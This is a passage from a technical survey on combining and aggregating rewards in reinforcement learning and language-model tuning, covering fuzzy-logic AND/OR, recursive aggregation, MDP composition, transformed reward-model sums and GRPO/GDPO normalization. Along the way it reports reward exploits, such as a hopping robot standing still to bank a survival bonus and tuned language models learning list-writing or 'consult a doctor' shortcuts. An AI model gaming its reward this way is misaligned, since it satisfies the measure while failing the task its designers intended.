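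The 1 is a bonus for not falling over. An agent that stands still collects it at every step and totals about 1,000. An agent that moves forward but soon loses its balance can get the same total, so the total doesn't distinguish the two. The FPL formula gives standing still a score of 0.000038, because every limb has to move forward for the speed objective to count as met.

The power mean is only partly responsible for removing this exploit. The FPL formula also leaves out the bonus, and without it, standing still would earn roughly zero under the original reward too. The choice of mean still matters for the scores that FPL uses, because a robot that stands still with little effort scores well on saving energy, and an ordinary average of its speed and energy scores could be close to 0.5.

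BPG starts faster, but El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that it performs worse than other algorithms after long training, at least when measured by the original reward. They set $p$ to 0 or −1 throughout and report that reasonable changes in $p$ and the offsets don't fundamentally change the behaviour.

Designers still have to make some choices that resemble weights. In the pendulum task, the formula is $F_{\text{angle}}^2$ AND $F_{\text{actuation}}$, where $F_{\text{angle}}$ measures how upright the pendulum is and $F_{\text{actuation}}$ measures how little force the agent uses. El Mabsout and colleagues square the angle score to emphasize it. With a geometric mean, this ranks policies the same way as giving the angle score twice the weight of the actuation score. Squaring also makes a half-upright pendulum count as a quarter upright, which is the distortion that idempotence was supposed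 to prevent.

### Does the combined score keep its meaning?

FPL combines values, and as the first section showed, an agent can do well on combined values by serving its objectives in turn. This is possible even though El Mabsout and colleagues claim that their operations preserve the meaning of fulfillment. Suppose an agent scores (1, 0) at odd steps and (0, 1) at even steps, with a discount factor close to 1. Each objective averages about 0.5 over time, so FPL gives the AND a score of about 0.5. Combining the scores at each step and then averaging would give 0.

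The table compares this agent with one that meets both objectives at odd steps and neither at even steps.

| Agent | AND of the averages (FPL) | Average of AND at each step | OR of the averages (FPL) | Average of OR at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between the objectives | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Meets both, then neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

FPL scores the two agents identically because it uses only the averages. It gives the alternating agent the same score for AND as for OR, although the agent meets exactly one of the two objectives at every step. For $p \le 0$, AND of the averages is never lower than the average of AND, so FPL can overstate how often objectives are met together but can't understate it.

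Whether this matters depends on the objectives. A robot that has to keep two rooms clean can reasonably alternate between them, and 0.5 describes its work fairly. But a car that alternates between being safe and being fast is never both at once, so 0.5 is not a fair description of its driving. The designer can handle the second case by combining safety and speed at each step into a single reward between 0 and 1, but the agent can then no longer neglect one objective temporarily for a better long-run result.

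Averaging over time also distorts the values of objectives that an agent needs to achieve only once. Suppose a lander touches down after 200 steps and scores 1 for "landed" at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, its fulfillment Q-value at the start is $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, even if the landing is perfect and certain. An objective that the lander meets from the first step, such as staying level, can score close to 1. El Mabsout and colleagues leave designers to make sure these values represent what they intend. The highest score over time would measure "landed" more faithfully than the discounted average, but the standard Bellman equation computes only discounted sums.

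## Replacing the discounted sum: recursive aggregation and categorical composition, 2022–2025

Even an agent with a single objective receives a reward at each step and has to combine these rewards into one number, usually their discounted sum. Temporal logic instead uses the highest or lowest score over a run. An investor may want a high average return with little risk, and a chemist looking for a drug cares only about the best compound found.

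Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, suggest that designers leave the reward for each step alone and change how the agent aggregates rewards over time. In their example, an agent can take one of three routes, and the best route depends on the aggregation:

| Rewards along the route | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | **9** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
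| 4, 4 | 8 | **4** | 4 | **4** |
| 0, 6 | 6 | 3 | **6** | 0 |

### Aggregating one reward at a time

Tang and colleagues build an aggregation from three parts. The initial value is the result for an empty list of rewards. The update rule, written $\triangleright$, combines a reward with the result for all later rewards. The readout turns the final result into a single number. In the table, $r$ is the new reward and the other letters stand for the numbers the agent tracks.

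| Aggregation | Initial value | Update | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 0 | $r + \gamma s$ | $s$ |
| Discounted maximum | $-\infty$ | $\max(r, \gamma h)$ | $h$ |
| Discounted minimum | $\infty$ | $\min(r, \gamma l)$ | $l$ |
| Mean | $(0, 0)$ | $(k+1,\ s+r)$ | $s/k$ |
| Variance | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(k+1,\ s+r,\ q+r^2)$ | $q/k - (s/k)^2$ |

The mean needs two numbers because the mean of the later rewards doesn't determine the new mean. The lists (4) and (4, 4) both have a mean of 4, but putting a 1 in front gives 2.5 for the first and 3 for the second. The agent therefore also has to know how many rewards there are. If $k$ later rewards have a mean of $m$, their sum is $km$. Adding $r$ makes the sum $km + r$, spread over $k+1$ rewards:

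$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{km + r}{k+1}$$

The agent can track either the length and the mean or, as in the table, the length and the sum. For the route (1, 3, 5), it starts from (0, 0) and works backwards through (1, 5) and (2, 8) to (3, 9), so the mean is 9/3 = 3.

Some aggregations don't fit this scheme. For example, an agent may have to remember every reward to compute an exact median, so storing a fixed number of values isn't enough.

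### Algebra fusion

Tang and colleagues derive a Bellman equation using algebra fusion, a technique from functional programming. It merges a process that produces a list with one that consumes it, so the program never builds the list. Here the policy and the environment produce the list of rewards, and the aggregation consumes it.

Suppose the environment is deterministic. Let $\text{gen}(s)$ be the list of rewards that a policy collects from state $s$, and let $\tau(s)$ be the aggregated result before the readout. If the first reward is $r$ and the next state is $s'$, then $\text{gen}(s)$ is $r$ followed by $\text{gen}(s')$. Therefore

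$$\tau(s) = \text{agg}(r, \text{gen}(s')) = r \triangleright \text{agg}(\text{gen}(s')) = r \triangleright \tau(s')$$

At a terminal state, $\tau$ is the initial value. If the update is $r + \gamma s$, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy. The derivation works because the aggregation is a homomorphism, meaning that putting a reward at the front of the list corresponds to applying the update to the list's aggregate.

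The equation holds for every aggregation of this kind, but a learning algorithm that starts from a guess also needs the equation to have only one solution. Tang and colleagues prove that it does if the update is a contraction, which means that it shrinks the distance between any two results by at least a fixed factor below 1. (If their measure of distance can be zero for different results, the solution is unique only up to such differences.)

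Unlike the discounted maximum, the ordinary maximum isn't a contraction, so its equation can have many solutions, as can the equation for recurring goals in temporal logic. For a robot that waits forever with a reward of 0, every nonnegative number satisfies $v = \max(0, v)$, but only 0 satisfies the discounted equation $v = \max(0, 0.9v)$.

Discounting can make the maximum too low, though. For the lander from the previous section, the ordinary maximum would correctly score "landed" as 1, but the discounted maximum is 0.13, the same as the discounted average. If every run is certain to end, the agent doesn't need discounting, because it can calculate the values backwards from the terminal states.

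### Why optimizing requires more than evaluating

So far the policy has been fixed. To find the best policy, the agent must also rank the results, which it can do by comparing their readouts. Tang and colleagues replace the Bellman equation with an optimality equation, in which the agent chooses the action with the best $r \triangleright \tau^*(s')$. They prove that the best policy, defined as one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state, satisfies this equation. For some aggregations, no such policy exists.

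Such a policy might not exist when the update doesn't preserve order, meaning that putting the same reward in front of two futures can reverse their ranking. Sums, maxima and minima preserve order, but the mean doesn't. Suppose an agent first gets a reward of 0 and then chooses between a single reward of 4 and three rewards of 3.

| Where the agent compares them | One reward of 4 | Three rewards of 3 |
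|---|---|---|
| At the choice | 4 | 3 |
| At the start, including the 0 | 2 | 2.25 |

An agent that follows the optimality equation takes the single reward because it gives the higher mean from the choice onward. Measured from the start, the agent's mean is then 2, whereas taking the three rewards would have given 2.25.

This reversal also violates Bowling and colleagues' axiom of temporal $\gamma$-indifference, because the difference between the two futures goes from 1 to −0.25 and the axiom's factor can't be negative. An agent can avoid the problem by adding the number and sum of its past rewards to the state, but one reason for changing the aggregation was to avoid a larger state.

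Tang and colleagues prove that the solution to the optimality equation is unique if the update is a contraction and the measure of distance is consistent with the ranking.

### Expectations and maxima

When rewards are random, taking the maximum of the expected rewards can also favour the wrong choice. Suppose a chemist has two independent attempts at making a compound and only the better result counts. A reliable method scores 0.6 each time, while an experimental method scores 1 or 0 with equal probability. The experimental method's expected score is 0.5 on each attempt, so the maximum of its expected scores is 0.5, and the reliable method looks better. But at least one of the two experimental attempts succeeds with probability 0.75, so the expected maximum is 0.75, which is higher than the reliable method's 0.6.

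Exchanging an expectation with a maximum can change the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. According to Tang and colleagues, Quah and Quek overlooked the difference in 2006. They wanted to maximize the expected discounted maximum of the rewards, but they exchanged the two operations, so their method maximized the discounted maximum of the expected rewards. Gottipati and colleagues pointed out the error in 2020.

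An agent can evaluate a policy correctly by learning the whole probability distribution of the aggregated result and averaging only at the end, but this doesn't ensure that it chooses well. Suppose the aggregate is the maximum reward. With no earlier rewards, a certain reward of 3 is better than an even chance of 5 or 0, which averages 2.5. If the agent has already earned a 3, the certain reward leaves its maximum at 3, while the gamble gives an expected maximum of 4. The best choice therefore depends on past rewards, even though the maximum preserves order when rewards are certain.

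Tang and colleagues leave most of the theory for random environments to future work. They consider the expected maximum and the maximum of expected rewards useful for different purposes. In one experiment, an agent has to reach a goal in changing winds. They acknowledge that the agent's policy is random and that their algorithm therefore aggregates expected rewards.

### What agents learn under different aggregations

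The first experiment used a grid of three rows and four columns. The agent started in the top-left corner and received 10 for reaching the bottom-right corner, with a different penalty for each move on the way. Two routes show the effect of the aggregation:

| Aggregation | Rewards −4, −1, −2, −1, 10 | Rewards −3, −2, −2, −2, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum ($\gamma = 0.9$) | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 |
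| Discounted maximum ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Discounted minimum ($\gamma = 0.9$) | −4 | −3 |

The first route scores higher under the sum and the mean, and the second scores higher under the minimum because its worst move has a smaller penalty. The penalties don't affect the maximum, so all five-move routes score the same. The minimum also creates a tie on the bottom edge, two moves from the goal. Stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it both incur a penalty of 2 and have a value of −2, so the agent has no incentive to finish.

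Tang and colleagues then trained three simulated robots with five aggregations, using four random seeds. They present the averages as charts and describe the behaviour:

- **Lunar Lander:** maximizing the highest reward led to aggressive thrusting and a greater risk of crashing. Maximizing the lowest reward made the lander cautious. Maximizing the sum minus the variance kept it in the air until time ran out, because both a landing and a crash bring an unusually large reward or penalty.
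- **Hopper:** the maximum made the one-legged robot lose its balance, and the minimum made it stand completely still.
- **Ant:** the maximum made the four-legged robot run too fast and roll over. With the minimum it stayed close to the ground and eventually collapsed, which ended the run early. The sum minus the variance produced steadier walking and longer runs.

In the final experiment, the agent divided its money between 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. Its objective was the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. This ratio can be computed recursively because both parts have recursive updates. Tang and colleagues trained on ten overlapping five-year periods, evaluated on the year after each period and tested on the year after that. They compared their method with two others that change the rewards. One uses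 an approximation of each step's contribution to the Sharpe ratio as the reward, and the other uses the change in the ratio from one step to the next.

| Method | Average Sharpe ratio in testing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate contribution | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Change in the ratio | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 | 0.92 |

Recursive aggregation had the best or nearly the best result in eight of the ten test years, but its lead of 0.64 over the second-best method is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

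Tang and colleagues' algorithm evaluates each decision by the Sharpe ratio of the returns from that point on, so it considers the whole trajectory only for the first decision. Their claim that the method optimizes the exact Sharpe ratio over the entire trajectory is therefore too strong. Ignoring past rewards makes no difference when the objective is a sum, because they add the same amount to every option, but past returns can change which option gives the best Sharpe ratio or mean over the whole trajectory.

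### Does leaving the rewards alone keep their meaning?

Tang and colleagues point out that rewards often have a meaning of their own, which is a reason not to change them. In the investment task, for example, a return of 2% describes the portfolio's performance, and the Sharpe ratio is a standard measure that investors know how to read. Changing how the rewards are aggregated keeps both intact.

In other tasks, the designer chose the rewards to be summed. In Hopper, for example, the bonus for not falling over makes longer runs worth more in a sum. With the minimum, the same bonus no longer makes longer runs worth more, but gives the robot a safe score for standing still, whereas one stumble while hopping could lower the score for the whole run. El Mabsout and colleagues found the same exploit in agents trained on the original sum.

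The aggregation can also introduce new distortions. A discounted minimum no longer measures the worst event. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash with a reward of −10 twenty steps from now counts as −1.2, so the agent would choose it over a scratch with a reward of −2 now. The sum minus the variance depends on the unit of reward. Suppose one run has a sum of 10 and a variance of 4, and another has a sum of 5 and no variance. The first scores 6 and the second 5. Doubling every reward doubles the sums but quadruples the variance, so the scores become 4 and 10 and the ranking reverses.

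Changing the aggregation therefore preserves the meaning of each reward but not necessarily of the total. It also can't separate objectives that the designer has already merged. Hopper's reward at each step is a sum, so no aggregation over time can reveal which part caused a low score. Tang and colleagues see changing the rewards and changing the aggregation as complementary, and they suggest extending their method to several objectives as future work.

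### Composing whole decision processes

Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2022), in *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning*, keep the discounted sum but compose whole Markov decision processes (MDPs), including their states, actions and transitions. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. Their objects are MDPs, and a map from one to another matches states with states and actions with actions and must preserve transition probabilities and rewards.

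A pullback, also called a fiber product, combines two processes that both map into a third. It keeps the pairs of states, one from each process, that map to the same state in the third, and does the same for actions. If both processes are parts of the third, the pullback is their intersection.

Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles. To make the robot avoid an obstacle, they "puncture" the process by removing the obstacle's states and every action that has any chance of entering them. Puncturing the grid separately at obstacle 1 and obstacle 2 gives two processes. The pullback of these processes is the grid without either obstacle, so it expresses "avoid 1 AND avoid 2" exactly, which the Boolean task algebra can't do.

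However, the pullback combines the tasks, not their solutions. As with Leahy and colleagues' prioritized safety, the best route around each obstacle may go through the other, in which case the agent has to learn again on the combined task.

A pushout, the opposite of a pullback, glues two processes together along a part that they share. Bakirtzis and colleagues claim that gluing the two punctured grids along their intersection restores the original grid. This holds if no single action involves both obstacles. But if the obstacles are next to each other, the move from obstacle 1 to obstacle 2 is missing from both punctured grids, so gluing can't restore it.

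The journal version, *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares pushouts to assembling a puzzle. Bakirtzis and colleagues also use pushouts to merge states that are equivalent by symmetry, so that the agent has less to learn.

### Learning a task in parts

Pushouts can join tasks that the agent performs in sequence. In Bakirtzis and colleagues' main example, a robot arm has to catch a moving object in a box and place it on a shelf outside. They divide the task into stages:

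1. In *Box*, a state records the position of the arm and the position of the object. If the box has 1,000 possible positions, there are 1,000,000 states.
2. *Fetch* is the part of *Box* where the two positions are the same. It has only 1,000 states, because one position now describes both.
3. *Move* glues *Fetch* to the space outside the box, along the region where the two overlap.
4. *Place* is the part of *Move* where the object is on the shelf.

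Gluing *Box* and *Move* along *Fetch* gives a single process for the whole task. Bakirtzis and colleagues call such a chain a zig-zag diagram. They prove that learning the best policy for each stage separately and following these policies in sequence is optimal for the whole task under two conditions.

The first condition is that the agent can't undo a completed stage. A designer can always meet this condition by removing the actions that would undo a stage, such as letting go of the object. The guarantee then applies to the reduced process, which may exclude a better solution that uses those actions.

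The second condition is that the best way to complete a stage doesn't depend on what comes next. The coffee example from the section on temporal logic violates it, because the nearest coffee machine isn't the best one for the whole trip. The 2022 preprint's formula for this condition doesn't exclude such cases, because it compares the values of two composite processes, which are already equal if the first condition holds. The proof needs the stronger requirement that the best action for the stage alone is also best for the whole task.

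The robot arm meets both conditions if the object is stationary and the designer removes the actions that separate the arm from the object. The arm then always picks up the object in the same place, so how the arm got there doesn't affect the rest of the task. If the object moves, catching it quickly in a far corner may be worse overall than waiting until it comes closer to the shelf, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

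The designer has to choose the stages, specify how they overlap and check the conditions. Rewards must already agree wherever two processes overlap, so gluing can't resolve a conflict between objectives such as safety and speed. Puncturing also rules out only what the designer specifies. To keep two robots from colliding, Bakirtzis and colleagues remove every state in which both are in the same place, but robots in neighbouring cells can still swap places in a single step. If every action near an obstacle has a small chance of sending the robot into it, puncturing removes them all and leaves the robot with no available actions. The preprint contains no learning experiments, so it doesn't show how much training the approach would save in practice.

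## Combining reward models when training language models, 2024–2026

The previous sections covered reward functions that designers wrote themselves. Developers of language models usually learn the reward from people's choices instead, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. They also want several properties at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so they have to combine learned rewards whose scores have no natural unit.

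### Rewards learned from comparisons

To train a reward model, a developer shows raters a prompt $x$ with two responses and asks which one is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the rater's choice depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training adjusts $r$, which is a neural network, until the probabilities fit the raters' choices. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. A reward of 3 therefore doesn't mean that a response is good.

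The developer then tunes the language model to earn high rewards. Without a restraint, the model can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The tuned model maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. This is Todorov's cost of steering, with the original model as the passive dynamics, and its solution has a similar form:

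$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, each extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

### Adding rewards multiplies policies

Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the models tuned on $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same $\beta$. Rearranging the solution gives $\exp(r_i/\beta) = Z_i\,\pi_i/\pi_0$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, substitute this into the solution for a weighted sum of rewards. For two rewards, the result is

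$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)^{1-w_1-w_2}\;\pi_1(y|x)^{w_1}\;\pi_2(y|x)^{w_2}$$

The factors $Z_i$ don't depend on the response, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Adding rewards therefore corresponds to multiplying the tuned policies and renormalizing.

If the weights add up to 1, the original model cancels out, leaving a geometric mean of the two policies. Haarnoja and colleagues' rule for averaging soft Q-functions gives the same mean, but only as an approximation. The mean is exact here because choosing a whole response is a single decision, with no later steps at which the policies could differ.

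For example, suppose three responses are equally likely under the original model. A model tuned for helpfulness gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and one tuned for harmlessness gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Multiplying the two probabilities for each response and renormalizing gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43, so the third response, which is acceptable under both models, becomes the most likely. Todorov's composition law expresses a soft OR by mixing policies instead of multiplying them. An equal mixture here would give 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30.

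### Why the product is approximate for single tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the models' probabilities for whole responses exactly would require summing over all possible responses to renormalize. In practice, a program multiplies the models' probabilities for each possible next token, renormalizes, picks a token and repeats. This amounts to adding the models' logits, the scores from which they compute token probabilities.

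The shortcut can reverse a preference. Suppose each response has two tokens, the original model assigns equal probability to all four responses, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | $\exp(r_1)$ | $\exp(r_2)$ | $\exp(r_1 + r_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| A2 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The exact combined policy starts with B 64% of the time, since 32 of the 50 points in the last column belong to B. But each tuned policy starts with A 56% of the time (10 points out of 18), because its best response starts with A. Multiplying these first-token probabilities and renormalizing gives A a probability of 61%. As with agents that add optimal values, each policy's probability for A is based on that policy alone choosing the tokens that follow.

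Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the shortcut on a simpler combination, a single tuned model and the original. Giving the tuned model a weight of $\lambda$ imitates retraining it with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. On a summarization task, a judge model rated the blended and retrained models similarly, even for some weights above 1. But the gap between them widened as $\lambda$ grew when measured by how often each assigned a higher probability to the summary people preferred. In a chat example with $\lambda = 10$, the text began to lose coherence. These experiments support moderate blending, but they don't test combining policies that favor different responses, like those in the table.

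### Turning a sum into AND

A product of policies resembles a logical AND, but a sum of raw Bradley–Terry rewards still lets a very high score on one property make up for a poor score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by deriving the reward from a stated goal.

Let $G = 1$ mean that a response is good. The goal is to write as the original model would, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\,P(G=1|x,y)$. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model has exactly this distribution if its reward is $\log P(G=1|x,y)$. (Other values of $\beta$ raise the probability to the power $1/\beta$.)

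It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response with reward $r^{\text{ref}}(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that preference, so the transformed reward is

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference reward, which they call centering, also removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model may add for each prompt. For several properties, they add the transformed rewards:

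$$\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big) = \log\prod_i P(G_i = 1|x,y) = \log P(\text{good on every property})$$

The last step assumes that the judgements are independent. The sum is then the logarithm of a probability, so the designer can interpret it as a statement about the response.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing two responses. After centering, a raw reward is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, so adding raw rewards multiplies the odds.

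| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being good on A | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Probability of being good on B | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Product of the odds | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.818 × 99 = 81 |
| Sum of raw rewards | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.446 |

The two responses have equal raw sums, although the second is more likely than not to fail on A. With the transformed rewards and $\beta = 1$, tuning makes the first response about 1.8 times as likely as the second (0.81 to 0.446) if the original model gave both equal probability.

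The transformation also limits the benefit of improving a response that is already good. Raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about 10 times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A learned reward model probably can't detect such small improvements reliably, so strongly rewarding them mostly amplifies its errors.

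### When judgements depend on each other

The independence assumption applies to a fixed prompt and response. Helpful answers may be more harmful in general, but for a given prompt and response, knowing the verdict on one property must not change the probability of the verdict on the other.

Helpfulness and harmlessness may not be independent when the question is about the dose of a strong painkiller. Suppose half of the raters imagine that a nurse is asking and judge the answer both helpful and harmless, while the other half imagine someone in crisis and judge it neither. The probability that the answer is good is 0.5 for each property and also 0.5 for both together, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.25. Multiplying would therefore rank this answer below one with independent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, which is good on both with probability 0.36. If instead half of the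 raters find the answer useful but too frank, and the rest find it safe but too guarded, the true probability that it is good on both is 0.

Separate reward models can't be used to distinguish these cases, because each measures only one property. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that solving the problem requires an extra assumption. If the two properties have probabilities $a$ and $b$, the probability that both hold lies between $\max(0, a+b-1)$ and $\min(a,b)$. These limits are the Łukasiewicz and minimum versions of fuzzy AND, and assuming independence gives the product $ab$. The choice among these three formulas matters little in the previous table, where the first response scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and the second between 0.44 and 0.45.

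Like the product in fuzzy logic, this AND is not idempotent. Two reward models that measure nearly the same property count it twice.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of conversations from Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each to train small reward models of 220 million parameters and the other half to tune PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw rewards, for which they tried nine weights and kept the best. They used a larger reward model, which the tuned models never trained against, to measure how often a response beat the original model's median score for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

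The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum at comparable distances from the original model, and the two rewards were more often similar in size. Its advantage grew when tuning moved the model far from the original, where the raw sum's performance fell. The transformed sum also won when the researchers skipped tuning and picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses. Wang and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to AND, since sampling leaves little room to exploit the reward model.

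In experiments with one reward at a time, models tuned on raw rewards learned shortcuts. Those trained for helpfulness wrote lists, and those trained for harmlessness told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. The transformation reduced both behaviors. Centering alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt did worse than the raw reward.

The evaluating model learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' mistakes. For single rewards, however, a separate language model used as a judge also favoured the transformation. The designer still has to set priorities. A lower reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, which shifts training towards the others. The reference works much like a weight, but its meaning is clearer because it specifies how good is good enough.

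### Normalizing each reward separately

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, can also lose information about rewards. The model writes several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

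With several rewards, developers usually add them first and then normalize. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show what this loses with two responses and two pass-or-fail criteria. One response fails both criteria, and the other passes one or both:

| The better response passes | Add, then normalize | Normalize each, then add |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | +0.71 and −0.71 | +0.71 and −0.71 |
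| Both criteria | +0.71 and −0.71 | +1.41 and −1.41 |

The usual method adds the rewards for each criterion, then divides by the standard deviation of the total within the group of responses to a prompt. Doubling the total also doubles its standard deviation, so the division cancels the increase. Training still encourages the better response, but the usual method loses information about how strongly the prompt should count relative to others. GDPO keeps this information by normalizing each reward within the group before adding the results, then rescaling the sums across the whole batch of prompts.

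Contrary to another claim by Liu, Dong and colleagues, GDPO does not separate three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other if the criteria have equal weights. The normalized rewards for the two criteria are negatives of each other, so with equal weights they cancel, and all three advantages are 0 under both methods.

GDPO usually outperformed GRPO in the experiments. Over five runs on tool use with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and formatting was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Another experiment rewarded a small reasoning model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, this model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO also cut the share of overlong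 responses from 91.5% to 6.5%. The model was more accurate with GDPO on the four other mathematics benchmarks too, but with two larger models, GRPO was slightly ahead on some of them.

Later papers report similar benefits from normalizing each reward separately. *Two is better than one* (2026) finds that the reward with the higher variance dominates a plain sum, and that separate normalization kept accuracy near its peak while accuracy with the plain sum drifted down. In *LightningRL* (2026), removing separate normalization made training noisier and slower and lowered peak performance. *BalCapRL* (2026) extends the argument to continuous rewards by proving that any two combinations of reward values with the same total produce the same training signal if the rewards are added before normalization.

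### When separate normalization backfires

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change from prompt to prompt. A reward on which the responses barely differ gets a very large weight. Suppose one response is correct and the other is wrong, but the wrong one scores 0.01 higher on both tone and formatting. In a plain sum, the correct response leads by 0.98, and normalizing the sum gives it an advantage of +0.71. With separate normalization, it gains 0.71 for correctness but loses 0.71 each for tone and formatting, for a total of −0.71, so training discourages the correct response.

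*RAGEN-2* (2026) analyses a related problem for a single reward. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the lowest possible noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward across responses.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports contrary results from its authors' training logs. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline in which other rewards counted only if the answer was correct. According to the logs, the version with five separately normalized rewards failed because it diluted the signal for correctness. This is weak evidence against the method in general, because one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. But it is consistent with the arithmetic above and suggests that a designer who normalizes rewards separately must still give correctness a large weight.

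Measuring how the rewards are related doesn't necessarily help. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts normalization for correlations between rewards. When it is combined with GDPO, this adjustment multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so it can't change which responses training encourages. The paper claims only that the two methods are compatible.

### Gated and multiplied rewards

A gate prioritizes one reward over another by granting the second only if the first is high enough. Liu, Dong and colleagues gave their length reward only to correct answers. If $c$ and $l$ are 1 for a correct and a short answer and 0 otherwise, the total is $c + cl$. A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2. Up to scale, this is Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative utility with $k_1 = 0.5$ and $k_2 = 0$.

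They compared the gate with ordinary weights on a 7-billion-parameter model. Brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, and reducing its weight to three quarters or one half had little effect. The gate had a clear effect:

| AIME results | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
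| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate made responses longer, as expected if brevity has lower priority. Combined with GDPO, the gate also raised accuracy above its level before training. Gating and separate normalization can therefore work together, although *What Broke & Why* presents them as alternatives.

Multiplying all the rewards has less consistent results. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared multiplying rewards with adding them. On science questions, multiplication raised one model's overall score from 41.4 to 44.4 but lowered another's from 63.2 to 54.3. On tool use, it raised one measure of accuracy from 27.8% to 33.7%. When the rewards were helpfulness and safety, the two methods gave almost the same results.

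### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues' own method, PRISM, again combines policies by taking their product. It trains a separate policy for each reward and a negative policy for responses that do badly on any reward. The policies share one network, and each has its own learned prefix. To write a response, PRISM adds the logits of the reward policies with chosen weights and subtracts those of the negative policy. A user can change the weights without retraining. In Liang and colleagues' tests, raising a reward's weight improved the matching measure.

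Liang and colleagues derive this rule for whole responses, then apply it to individual tokens without noting that it becomes an approximation. The separate policies train on responses generated by the combined policy, which may reduce the error. In an ablation, accuracy fell when each policy trained on its own responses instead.

PRISM had the best overall score for each of three models on science questions. With PRISM, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B gave correct and properly formatted answers to 28.4% of questions from GPQA, a hard benchmark, compared with 9.6% with the best alternative. Most of this gain came from formatting. The share of properly formatted answers rose from 27.7% to 81.3%, while accuracy rose from 30.8% to 33.0%.

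For another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an arithmetic error inflates PRISM's reported lead of 8.0 points. Its three GPQA scores are 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67, which average 47.62, but the results list 58.45. Correcting the average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. For the third model, the lead is 0.6 points.

### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

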